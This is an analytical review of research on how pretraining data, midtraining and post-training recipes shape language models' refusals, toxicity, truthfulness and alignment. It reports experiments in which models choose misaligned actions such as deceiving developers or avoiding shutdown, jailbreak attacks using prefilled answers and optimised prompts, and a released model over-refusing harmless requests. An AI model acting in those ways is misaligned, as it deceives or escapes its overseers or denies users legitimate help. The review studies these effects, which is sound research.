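In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse only in post-training. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B) and to an assistant built on each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the harmful requests and the assistants 90 per cent. Both groups refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests.

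Qwen and Gemma could have learned to refuse from chatbot answers on the web. Their developers may also have contributed, since Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus and Qwen's developers added instruction data to the pretraining of the next generation, Qwen 2. Llama 1 is more informative because Meta collected its web pages before ChatGPT came out. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in a short, blunt sentence, whereas the assistant built on it tended to explain its refusals at length.

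Kissane and colleagues also looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They calculated the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. When they added this difference to the activations of the Qwen and Gemma base models, the models refused more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. Removing the same component from the activations almost eliminated these two models' refusals. The component worked even when it came from the assistant's activations, so post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. Removal did not work in the Llama 1 base model, where post-training may have changed more. An assistant's refusal rate can therefore depend partly on what its base model had learned.

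Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. A comment under the post reports a rate of 13 per cent for Pythia 12B, whose training corpus also predates ChatGPT. When the commenter preceded each request with a sentence describing a conversation with a helpful and polite assistant, the rate rose to 100 per cent. That 87-point increase, with no change to the weights, is more than twice the gap between Pythia and Llama 1. In many of the extra refusals, the model claimed not to understand the request or to be incapable of it, and a count of stock phrases cannot distinguish these from caution.

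Even with identical wording for every model, a prompt format may suit some base models better than others. Qwen's base model worked well with the format of its own assistant, but Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until Kissane and colleagues adjusted the labels for the two speakers. The order of two options can also affect the result. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked base models whether short German messages came from a person or an AI. The OLMo 2 7B base model chose "AI" for 89 per cent of the messages with the options in one order and for none in the other. A comparison of base models is more convincing if it gives the same result in several formats.

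Sampling settings also affect measured toxicity. Suppose a base model's most likely continuation of every prompt is harmless, but toxic continuations have a total probability of 10 per cent. If the test always takes the most likely words, the model's toxicity rate is 0 per cent. If the test samples continuations according to their probabilities, the rate is about 10 per cent. Two base models could therefore tie under one setting and differ under the other. The same setting can also affect models differently. Touvron and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Llama 2's answers to factual prompts more uniform, even at settings that select less likely words more often, but its answers to creative prompts continued to vary.

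### Base models that have already practised following instructions

Testing base models works best if "base" means the same thing in every generation. EleutherAI trained Pythia only on the Pile. By OLMo 2, Ai2 was including FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, in midtraining. Walsh and colleagues report that FLAN made up 16.6 per cent of the 50-billion-token mix for the 7B model, or about 8.3 billion tokens in each run. For Olmo 3, Ai2 deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore already been trained on examples of some of what an assistant does, and if it declines a request more often than Pythia, that training is a possible reason.

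A researcher who counts midtraining text as part of the data can attribute its influence to the data as a whole, but not to the filtering of web pages, which most claims about cleaner pretraining data refer to.

A small amount of data late in pretraining can have a large effect. Walsh and colleagues took a 7B model at the end of pretraining and trained it on 576 million more tokens, about a third of them mathematics and the rest web pages. This added only about 0.015 per cent to the text the model had already seen, but its score on 200 school mathematics problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5 per cent. A different mix of 3.2 billion tokens, with the solutions written as computer code, lowered the score to 25.0 per cent, so additional training alone was not enough to improve it. These experiments tested mathematics, but a few hundred million tokens of polite dialogue might have a similar effect on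 refusals.

With a fully open model, a researcher can avoid this problem by testing the last checkpoint before midtraining. That checkpoint is unfinished because Ai2 lowers the learning rate to zero only during midtraining. She should therefore compare it with a checkpoint from the same point in the other model's training. Researchers cannot do this for Llama with what Meta has released.

### One recipe for several base models

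The other remedy is to keep post-training but apply the same recipe to every base model. Ai2 came close to this when it applied its published Tülu 3 recipe first to Meta's Llama 3.1 and then to OLMo 2. The recipe consists of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues changed the prompts for preference training and used answers only from models whose licences permit it. They also included answers from early OLMo 2 assistants so that the model could learn from examples of its own behaviour. After testing several learning rates, they chose much higher ones than those used for Llama 3.1. They added two more rounds of reinforcement learning for the 13B model because its mathematics scores were lower than they expected.

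They tested the resulting assistants on the same evaluation suite. Its safety score is an average over several tests, and higher is safer.

| Assistant | Post-training | Safety | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-0424 7B | An earlier Ai2 recipe | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Tülu 3, adapted | 93.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta's recipe | 70.2 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3 8B) | Tülu 3 | 75.4 | 55.0 |

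The safety score rose by 44 points from OLMo-0424 to OLMo 2. Between these releases, Ai2 replaced the post-training recipe and most of the web text, so either change could explain the rise. OLMo 2 also scores higher than Tülu 3 8B, and that comparison removes most of the difference in post-training. The exact size of this lead deserves little weight because it comes from one composite score in one evaluation.

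The lead belongs to the whole base model and cannot be assigned to the data. Write Y(B, T) for the safety score of base model B after post-training recipe T. If the recipe really is the same, the comparison measures

Y(OLMo 2, T) − Y(Llama 3.1, T),

which is the effect of exchanging one base model for the other. The two differ in corpus, tokenizer, normalisation and midtraining. Llama 3.1 8B also took about four times as much pretraining compute, which could have changed how it responds to fine-tuning. A common recipe isolates a data effect only if the base models differ in nothing but their data.

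There is also no perfect way to keep the recipe the same. An identical learning rate may suit one base model but not the other, and the difference between the assistants would then partly reflect that mismatch. If the developer tunes the settings for each model, as Ai2 did, the comparison is fairer but the recipes are no longer identical. Training on a model's own answers raises a similar difficulty, because the base model then influences the post-training data. The most informative test would report results with both fixed settings and settings tuned for each model.

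### Comparing models stage by stage

Ai2 publishes a checkpoint after each stage of OLMo 2's post-training, so researchers can see at which stage a score changes. Walsh and colleagues give the safety scores for all four model sizes.

| OLMo 2 | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

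The final 32B assistant scores 7.4 points lower on safety than the 7B, but the two differ by only 0.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gap therefore appears later, though someone who saw only the final scores might attribute it to the base models. The 32B model loses 6 points in the last stage alone, when Ai2 rewards it for correct mathematics and for following exact instructions. Supervised fine-tuning could also hide differences between the base models, because all the scores after it are close to the maximum of 100. Lighter post-training might make such differences easier to see.

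DPO raised the 32B model's TruthfulQA score from 61.3 to 73.5 while its safety score fell by about 2 points, so whether DPO makes a model "safer" depends on the measure.

Laubrock studied the same kind of checkpoints for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model family, along with the base and final versions of three other models. He did not use safety benchmarks. His main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI, using chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The models are unlikely to have seen the human-written messages and articles in training, because the messages were never published and the articles, as far as he knew, were not available in digital form. He measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text with

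d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

AUC is the probability that a model leans more towards "AI" for a random AI text than for a random human one, and z converts this probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of zero means chance performance, and a negative value means the model tends to lean more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts.

Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. Where checkpoints were available, most of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning. On textbook summaries, Apertus's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 in that stage and stayed near zero through the next three. OLMo 2's fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and ended at −0.44. Exceptions included Olmo 3 Instruct on chat messages, where d′ fell only during preference training.

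The newspaper results show how this can distort a comparison between generations. The Olmo 3 base model scored 0.60 and the OLMo 2 base model −0.14, a gap of 0.74. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 Think scored 0.08, Olmo 3 Instruct −0.28 and OLMo 2 −0.54. The gap between generations is then 0.62 if the researcher chooses Think and 0.26 if she chooses Instruct, although Think and Instruct come from the same base model. The second figure is the sum of two parts:

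0.26 = 0.74 (difference between the base models) − 0.48 (difference in what fine-tuning changed).

A researcher with checkpoints can calculate both parts, but one with only the final assistants can calculate only the total. The first part is still the difference between two whole base models, so anything else that differs between them can confound it. The second part may depend on the base model too, since a model that starts higher can fall further. These values are also imprecise, because the newspaper test has only 103 passages from 14 articles.

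The models contained the information needed to answer correctly both before and after post-training. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on their internal activations, and these separated human from AI texts well at both stages. At the positions of the text itself, classifiers trained on a base model's activations also worked on the assistant built from it, with little loss of accuracy. Two assistants that give equally poor answers may therefore still differ in what their base models learned, and a researcher with access to the weights can look for that difference directly.

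Laubrock also found that post-training corrected several base models' answers about whether negated statements were true, such as the statement that a city is not in a certain country. The base models had answered poorly even though their activations distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

A final experiment tested how much a few examples could do by fine-tuning the same OLMo 2 7B base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 judgements about who had written a news text. Adding correctly labelled judgements improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages the model tended to order the texts the wrong way round.

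## What controlled training runs show about data and safety

Laubrock could attribute the difference between his two fine-tuned models to about 2,000 examples because both started from the same base model. Doing the same for pretraining data requires controlled training runs, which measure the data's effect directly but cost far more because each model has to start from untrained weights. Several groups have trained models this way since 2023 to study safety, and most of these models have between 1 and 7 billion weights.

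### Filters for toxicity and for quality

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters and the same architecture and training code. They trained each model on a version of C4 or the Pile that they had changed in one way, by filtering for toxicity or quality, leaving out a source, or collecting the web pages in a different year.

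Longpre and colleagues scored C4 documents for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a public classifier, and removed those above a threshold. The loosest threshold left 98 per cent of the data and the strictest 61 per cent. They then gave the models prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations and, separately, fine-tuned them to recognise toxic text. Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Average scores on ordinary question answering also fell, by 2.7 per cent with the strictest filter, although some of that loss may come from having less text. When the researchers instead removed the 8 per cent of the data with the lowest toxicity scores, the resulting model recognised toxic text best of all and did 1.7 per cent better on question answering than a model trained on the full corpus.

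The quality filter uses a classifier that Google also used for PaLM. It rates how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated 9 per cent of C4 improved question answering by 2.5 per cent. Quality filtering also made the models better at recognising toxic text, but they produced more of it, possibly because documents with high toxicity scores also tended to have higher quality scores, so removing low-rated pages left a larger share of toxic ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-rated pages also made the output more toxic. Either the relationship is more complicated than a single quality score can capture, or part of the difference is seed noise.

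Developers usually apply both kinds of filter. If a developer tightens both, the base model could become more or less toxic, depending on which effect is larger. Readers therefore can't tell from a description of a new corpus as "more carefully filtered" whether the change in data made the model more or less toxic. The size of the toxicity filter's effect is also uncertain, because Perspective was used both to select the documents and to score the models' output. Some of the improvement may be specific to what Perspective detects, much as C4 looks almost free of toxic text when measured with a word list like the one used to filter it.

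The experiments on sources are relevant to the change from Pythia to OLMo, because OLMo's corpus lacks the Books3 collection that was in Pythia's. Removing all the books from the Pile, about 7 per cent of the text, reduced toxic generation by an average of 6.2 per cent over three tests. Removing Common Crawl, which is nearly four times as large, reduced it by only 2.1 per cent, and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2 per cent. The missing books could therefore reasonably explain part of any fall in toxicity. The evidence is not strong, because much of the 6.2 per cent comes from one test on which the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with reported margins of 0.7 and 0.8.

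To test the effect of data age, Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 that end in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned and tested each one on five tasks with news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. The models did worse as the gap between the pretraining data and the test grew, whether the data was older or newer, and fine-tuning on text from the test year did not remove the effect. A one-year gap in pretraining lowered performance about one-seventh as much as a one-year gap in fine-tuning. None of the five tasks measures safety, but scores on tests such as ToxiGen and TruthfulQA could drift for this reason alone, because their questions stay the same while each generation's corpus gets newer.

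### Effects that reverse after post-training

All of these toxicity scores come from models that had not been trained to behave as assistants. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of toxic pretraining data survives later attempts to remove toxicity. They trained Olmo-1B models on mixes of C4 and posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, with 4chan making up between 0 and 25 per cent of each mix. They kept C4 at about 20 billion tokens, so adding 4chan posts raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion. They trained two models with different seeds for each mix.

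They then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, DPO on general preference data, and steering. Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity during generation, and they applied it in 30 attention heads selected for the purpose. The table gives average toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100. These scores are not comparable with Meta's ToxiGen percentages for Llama, which come from a different classifier.

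| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | +8.10 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | −3.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | −1.65 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | −11.41 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | −20.05 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | −17.19 |

Adding 4chan posts to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic, but after every treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained with those posts was less toxic than the one trained without them. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO. The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than about 10 to 15 per cent of the data. The figures for strong steering overstate the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the other model's. Weak steering did little damage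 to either.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the reversal by how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept such as toxicity roughly as a direction among its activations, and it has to fit in more concepts than it has dimensions. They measure the overlap of concept i with the others as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where v_i is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. An overlap of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to every other, and an overlap of 1 means that it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. If toxicity overlaps heavily with something harmless, any treatment that suppresses toxicity also damages the harmless concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, at least one concept must have an overlap of 0.43 or more. The concepts that were rare in the training data had the highest overlap, which fell as they became more common.

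The evidence for this mechanism in the larger models is more modest. Li, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head. The classifiers were on average about 1 percentage point more accurate when 4chan posts made up 25 per cent of the corpus than when it contained none, although the improvement was concentrated in the best heads, which matter most for steering. They also attacked the steered models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. The attack succeeded 46 per cent of the time on the C4 model and 38.5 per cent on the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan data. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

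A similar reversal occurs with text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models imitate the AI systems described in their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed documents that mention AI or malevolent machines, about 9 per cent of the web text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. For two others, they kept everything and added synthetic stories, articles and papers, equal to about 1 per cent of the corpus, in which AI systems act either well or badly.

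The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. They had based thousands of synthetic documents on each scenario drawn from articles, but none on the scenarios drawn from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the base models chose the misaligned action.

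| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios from articles (%) | Scenarios from textbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Synthetic bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Synthetic good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

The two corpora behind the fall from 45 to 31 per cent differ only in their text about AI, which supports the suspicion that a newer corpus can change a model's behaviour simply because people have written more about AI. The stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, even on the textbook scenarios, where the stories of bad behaviour had no effect.

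Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, closely following Olmo 3's recipe. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of the article scenarios, and the model with stories of good behaviour in 9 per cent. The gap between them was 25 points, down from 36 before this training. The model with stories of bad behaviour went from being the worst of the four to doing better than the one with ordinary web text. Like Li, Chen and colleagues, Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target.

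In another experiment, the effect of the pretraining data depended on whether post-training made use of it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with and without a short verdict after every 100 words or so stating whether the preceding passage was safe. They then fine-tuned each model on part of the Tülu 3 data, again with and without verdicts. The experiment therefore covers all four combinations of pretraining and post-training, with and without verdicts, whereas comparisons between releases never cover all four combinations of old and new data with old and new post-training.

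The table shows the percentage of 330 harmful requests that each assistant complied with when an attacker had already written the first 20 characters of its answer.

| Pretraining text | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.2 | 17.7 |
| With verdicts | 65.5 | 7.5 |

The change in pretraining data made practically no difference to compliance after ordinary fine-tuning, but reduced it by 10 points, about four standard errors, after matching fine-tuning. On one set of prompts optimised to defeat refusals, the verdicts in pretraining raised compliance from 35.7 to 60.2 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning and lowered it from 7.4 to 1.6 per cent under matching fine-tuning. In another test, the base model produced harmful completions for 2.9 per cent of prompts when pretrained with the verdicts and 9.9 per cent without them, so the verdicts had clearly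 changed it. A researcher who saw only the ordinarily fine-tuned assistants would have missed this effect or got its direction wrong.

### The stage at which a model sees the data

Training on the same documents in the same proportions can produce different models depending on when the documents appear in training. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding their synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of extra training. The base models' choices shifted more when the documents came later, although both late versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens instead of 5.5 billion.

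After post-training, late insertion no longer had an advantage, but late data was still very efficient. The assistant trained on data showing good behaviour throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the one trained on such data only in the final billion tokens. Post-training reversed the effect of stories of bad behaviour when they appeared throughout pretraining, but when they came late, the increase in misaligned choices could persist in the finished assistant.

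This is another reason to examine the midtraining mixes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 separately from the rest of their training data, since a few hundred million tokens would barely change a count over a whole corpus.

A series of experiments on text rewritten for safety also tested timing. In the original experiment, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined several changes in one model of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for harmful content and had another model rewrite unsafe passages with an explanation of the danger. A page about postcards of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and added essays with moral lessons. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful text so that the model would learn to predict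 the tag when its own output became unsafe.

Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. This is good evidence that changes during pretraining can make a model safer, but it does not separate the effect of filtering from the effects of rewriting, refusals or tags. The combined measures count as one large change of corpus in the terms used for release comparisons.

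In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same rewritten pages and refusals but varied when they added them. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the new material after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received it from 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the safe-only model, which never received it, was the least safe. The models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were still safer than the safe-only model after instruction tuning.

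The best starting point depended on how the text was generated. Sam and colleagues also tested a search that keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards those most likely to lead to the warning tag. With this search, models trained with the tags from the beginning were usually the safest, presumably because they had learned the association best. But starting at 20 or 60 per cent of training worked better against prompts optimised to defeat refusals, even with the search.

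In Sam and colleagues' design, models that start on the rewritten material later also see less of it, so timing and amount change together. They argue that timing must matter in its own right, because safety does not rise steadily with the amount. This does not follow, because a moderate amount could be better than a small or a large one, as with the 4chan posts. To separate the two explanations, they would have to give every model the same number of rewritten tokens and fit them into a shorter period for the models that start later. Tice and colleagues' base models are stronger evidence for timing, because the smaller amount, given later, had the larger effect.

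### Safer in which respect?

The toxicity filter in Longpre and colleagues' experiment improved one safety-related ability and harmed another, so the same corpus can be safer for a chatbot that writes text and worse for a moderation system that must recognise abuse. Other experiments measured further outcomes, which need not improve or worsen together.

Some filtering aims to remove knowledge rather than change behaviour. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out pretraining text on technical topics that could contribute to biological risks. Tice and colleagues, who built their unfiltered model on one of the *Deep Ignorance* checkpoints, cite the work as showing that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of the filtered topics. O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering, because training away a model's refusals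 does not supply the missing knowledge. A refusal test would not detect this benefit, since two models could refuse equally often even if only one had dangerous knowledge.

Such filtering works less well when the model can infer the harmful answer from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues invented a world of artificial drugs and health effects, and trained models with 135 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about it. They classed statements of a drug's side effects as harmless, and statements naming a drug that would cause a given injury as harmful. They removed every harmful statement from one corpus and fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful questions. An attacker who supplied the first word of the answer still got the correct harmful answer in 30.6 per cent of cases, because the model could work backwards from the side effects it had learned. When the harmful statements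 were rewritten as warnings instead, the attack succeeded in 43.0 per cent of cases. Removing both the harmful statements and the side effects brought the success rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

Another outcome is excessive refusal, where a model declines harmless requests. Li, Tang and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' released model and found that it refused to write a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and an advertisement for nappies. It followed precise instructions 13 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for Li, Tang and colleagues' own baseline. This is itself a comparison between releases, because the two models had different post-training and one was pretrained on six times as many tokens as the other. In Sam and colleagues' more closely matched runs, introducing the same kind of data earlier in pretraining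 slightly increased compliance with harmless requests under ordinary sampling. The released model's refusals may therefore come mainly from its post-training.

A change that improves behaviour can also reduce ability. Tice and colleagues' assistant whose pretraining included stories of good behaviour throughout averaged 45 per cent on seven capability tests, compared with 49 per cent for the one pretrained on ordinary web text. On a test of physical common sense, it scored 55 per cent, compared with 66. A comparison has to report both capability scores and misaligned choices, which fell sharply, to show both effects.

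### Did less filtering make Llama 2 easier to align?

One reason Touvron and colleagues gave for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's corpus was that a less filtered base model is better at tasks such as detecting hate speech. Longpre and colleagues' results directly support this. Each step towards stricter toxicity filtering made their models worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for the task.

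The other reason was the observation that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. To state it precisely, let n(D, s) be the smallest number of safety examples with which a model pretrained on corpus D reaches safety level s. The claim is then

n(lightly filtered, s) < n(heavily filtered, s).

Testing it requires models pretrained on at least two corpora, each fine-tuned several times with increasing numbers of examples. None of these studies did this. Meta varied the number of safety examples but used a single base model, while Li, Chen and colleagues varied the corpus but gave every model the same post-training.

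Their results still support the claim that less filtering saves post-training examples when the safety target is strict. After the same DPO training, the model pretrained on data with 10 per cent 4chan posts had a toxicity score of 27, and the C4 model had a score of 39. If the target is 30, the 4chan model has reached it, and the C4 model would need more examples, assuming that more would help. If the target is 45, the C4 model meets it before any post-training, at 41, while the 4chan model starts at 50 and needs some. For an assistant, the stricter target is the relevant one.

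The support is also much weaker for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models differed by less than 2 points. Li, Chen and colleagues also used general-purpose fine-tuning and preference data, whereas Meta's claim concerns examples chosen for safety.

The amounts of toxic text are also hard to compare. Meta's classifier gave a high toxicity score to about 0.2 per cent of Llama 2's English documents. The smallest addition of 4chan posts was 5 per cent, and C4 already contains some toxic text that its word-list filter did not remove. An effect seen at 10 per cent may be much smaller, or absent, when the only difference is the few documents that an ordinary filter would have removed from Llama 2's corpus.

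Sam and colleagues found that training only on safe text produced less safe assistants, but their better models were trained on rewritten versions of the harmful text and thousands of refusals, not on the original text. The result therefore favours teaching a model about harm over leaving the subject out of its training data, but leaves open whether raw toxic text has the same effect. The reversal in Tice and colleagues' models is closer to Meta's claim, since those models were trained on descriptions of bad behaviour and did better than the baseline. However, it did not hold for all late additions. Meta's observation is thus plausible for toxicity, particularly with preference training, but nobody has tested it in the form in which Meta stated it.

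### How far the results carry over to released models

Most of these models are much smaller than the releases they are meant to inform, and some were trained on far less text relative to their size. Li, Chen and colleagues' models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, Li, Tang and colleagues' main models on about 60, and Tice and colleagues' on about 80, compared with about 290 for Llama 2 7B and 870 for Olmo 3 7B. The models in the two studies of rewritten text are closer to the releases, at about 350, but have only 1.7 billion weights. Under the overlap explanation, the benefit of adding toxic text might shrink as models get larger, because a larger model has more dimensions in which to keep concepts apart and so might form a clear representation of toxicity from far fewer examples.

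Li, Tang and colleagues tested their method at four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion weights, and it gave the lowest attack success rate at each size. However, when safety verdicts appeared only in fine-tuning, larger models were much better than smaller ones at classifying unsafe text, which narrowed the advantage of including the verdicts in pretraining.

The changes to the data in these experiments are also larger or more targeted than those between most releases. No developer is known to have trained on a corpus that was one-tenth abusive forum posts, and Tice and colleagues wrote their documents to match nearly two-thirds of the scenarios in their test. The experiments establish that data can have such effects, but they don't measure how much of the difference between Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from a new mix of web pages.

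Few groups trained any model more than once. Li, Chen and colleagues trained two models for each mix, which is enough to reveal a large fluke but not to estimate well how much results vary with the random seed. Longpre and colleagues describe their experiments as single-shot, and Tice and colleagues did not have the compute to repeat runs that each took roughly 20,000 processor hours. Sam and colleagues report variation over five seeds, but for the attack success rates these appear to be five samples from each finished model, not five pretraining runs.

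Seed noise matters less for the largest effects. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 times the seed noise s. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent in misaligned choices would be within two standard deviations of zero only if s were at least about 13 points, more than ten times what Madaan and colleagues found on most ordinary benchmarks. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent would be within that range if s were about 2 points. Nobody has measured seed noise on these scenarios, so the smaller effect could be chance.

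## Statistics over many released models and new runs under one recipe

None of these controlled training runs explains why OLMo 2 behaves differently from the first OLMo. To explain that, a researcher needs to estimate how one of the missing models, which combine one release's data with the other's recipe, would behave. Few people can afford to train such a model at full size. Two cheaper options are to look for patterns across dozens of released models that combine data and recipe in different ways, or to test smaller models that other groups have trained on the relevant corpora under a single recipe.

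### A regression over 92 base models

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach and tried to predict benchmark scores from how developers built each model. It covers 92 dense base models from 2019 to 2024, the largest with 110 billion weights. These include most of the Pythia models, the first OLMo 7B and several models from Llama 1, 2 and 3.

Liu and colleagues described each model by around fifty features. Some concern architecture, such as the number of weights and the type of normalisation. Others concern the data, including the number of training tokens and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic papers. Many developers do not publish these shares, so they also inferred them from the models' output, since a base model with no prompt tends to write the kinds of text it was trained on. They gave each base model only the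 marker that begins a document, let it write 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and had GPT-4o mini sort the texts into the same categories. Among models with public corpora, the share of web-like output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web text in the corpus, but the correlation for books was only 0.37.

They predicted the scores with regression trees. A tree sorts the models by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 3 billion weights, and predicts a score for each resulting group. Their method, XGBoost, adds up the predictions of 50 or 100 small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. To check the predictions by three-fold cross-validation, they divided the models into three groups and predicted the scores of each group with trees fitted to the other two. For each benchmark, they started with the numbers of weights and tokens and kept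 adding whichever feature reduced the error most, until no feature helped.

The table gives the average error for TruthfulQA, which they ran in its multiple-choice form.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Median score of the models used for fitting | 3.72 |
| Simple formula with weights and tokens | 3.40 |
| Trees with weights and tokens | 2.75 |
| Trees with five further features | 2.29 |

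The additional features reduced the error by 17 per cent, which is less than half a percentage point, or about four of the 817 questions. They were the share of web-like text in the model's output, two measures of its style, the share of English in the corpus, and the type of normalisation. They did not include the published share of web pages in the corpus.

Liu and colleagues report that this improvement is highly significant, but they calculated its significance by repeating the regression 50 times on the same 92 models with different random seeds. The repetitions show that the result does not depend on one particular seed, but not that the same features would help predict the scores of new models. Because there were about fifty features to choose from, some may have been useful only by chance.

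Model size and training tokens alone predict TruthfulQA scores poorly. A standard scaling formula based on them accounts for 29 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 85 per cent on GSM8K, and scores seem to fall and then rise as models grow. Llama 2's scores rose with size in Meta's tests, but a researcher cannot assume from this that extra compute makes every small base model more truthful.

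### What the web association means

To find out how each feature influenced the predictions, Liu and colleagues calculated SHAP values. These apply the Shapley value, the average over all orders of change used earlier to divide a difference between data and recipe, to the features of a regression. For one language model, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

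where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. Here k is the number of features, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the regression's average prediction when it knows only the features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when i is added.

Suppose the average prediction is 40 per cent. It falls to 38 if the regression uses only the fact that a model generates a lot of web-like text, rises to 41 if it uses only the model's size, and falls to 37 if it uses both. The web feature changes the prediction by −2 when it is added first and by −4 when it is added second, so its SHAP value is −3. Size has a SHAP value of 0, the average of +1 and −1.

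For TruthfulQA, more web-like output went with lower predicted scores. This result describes the regression, which uses data from existing models to predict how models that nobody trained would score. If the regression attributes the effect of something else to web text, the SHAP values contain the same error.

If a smaller share of a model's output is web-like text, other categories must make up more of it. Liu and colleagues' category for reference works includes textbooks and chat-style instruction data, and they note that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as Microsoft's Phi, use more question words. A low share of web text could therefore partly indicate that a model was trained to answer questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found raises scores on multiple-choice tests.

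Liu and colleagues tested the association directly by training small models, each with 460 million weights, on Dolma. Web pages made up 30, 50 or 90 per cent of the text, and the other sources stayed in constant proportion to one another. Each run stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the length they had planned the learning rate for. Because they expected small differences in accuracy, they also calculated a margin loss, which measures how much more probable the best false answer is than the best true one under the model, so a lower loss is better.

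| Web pages in the corpus (%) | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.86 | 0.2363 |
| 50 | 28.40 | 0.2342 |
| 90 | 28.03 | 0.2462 |

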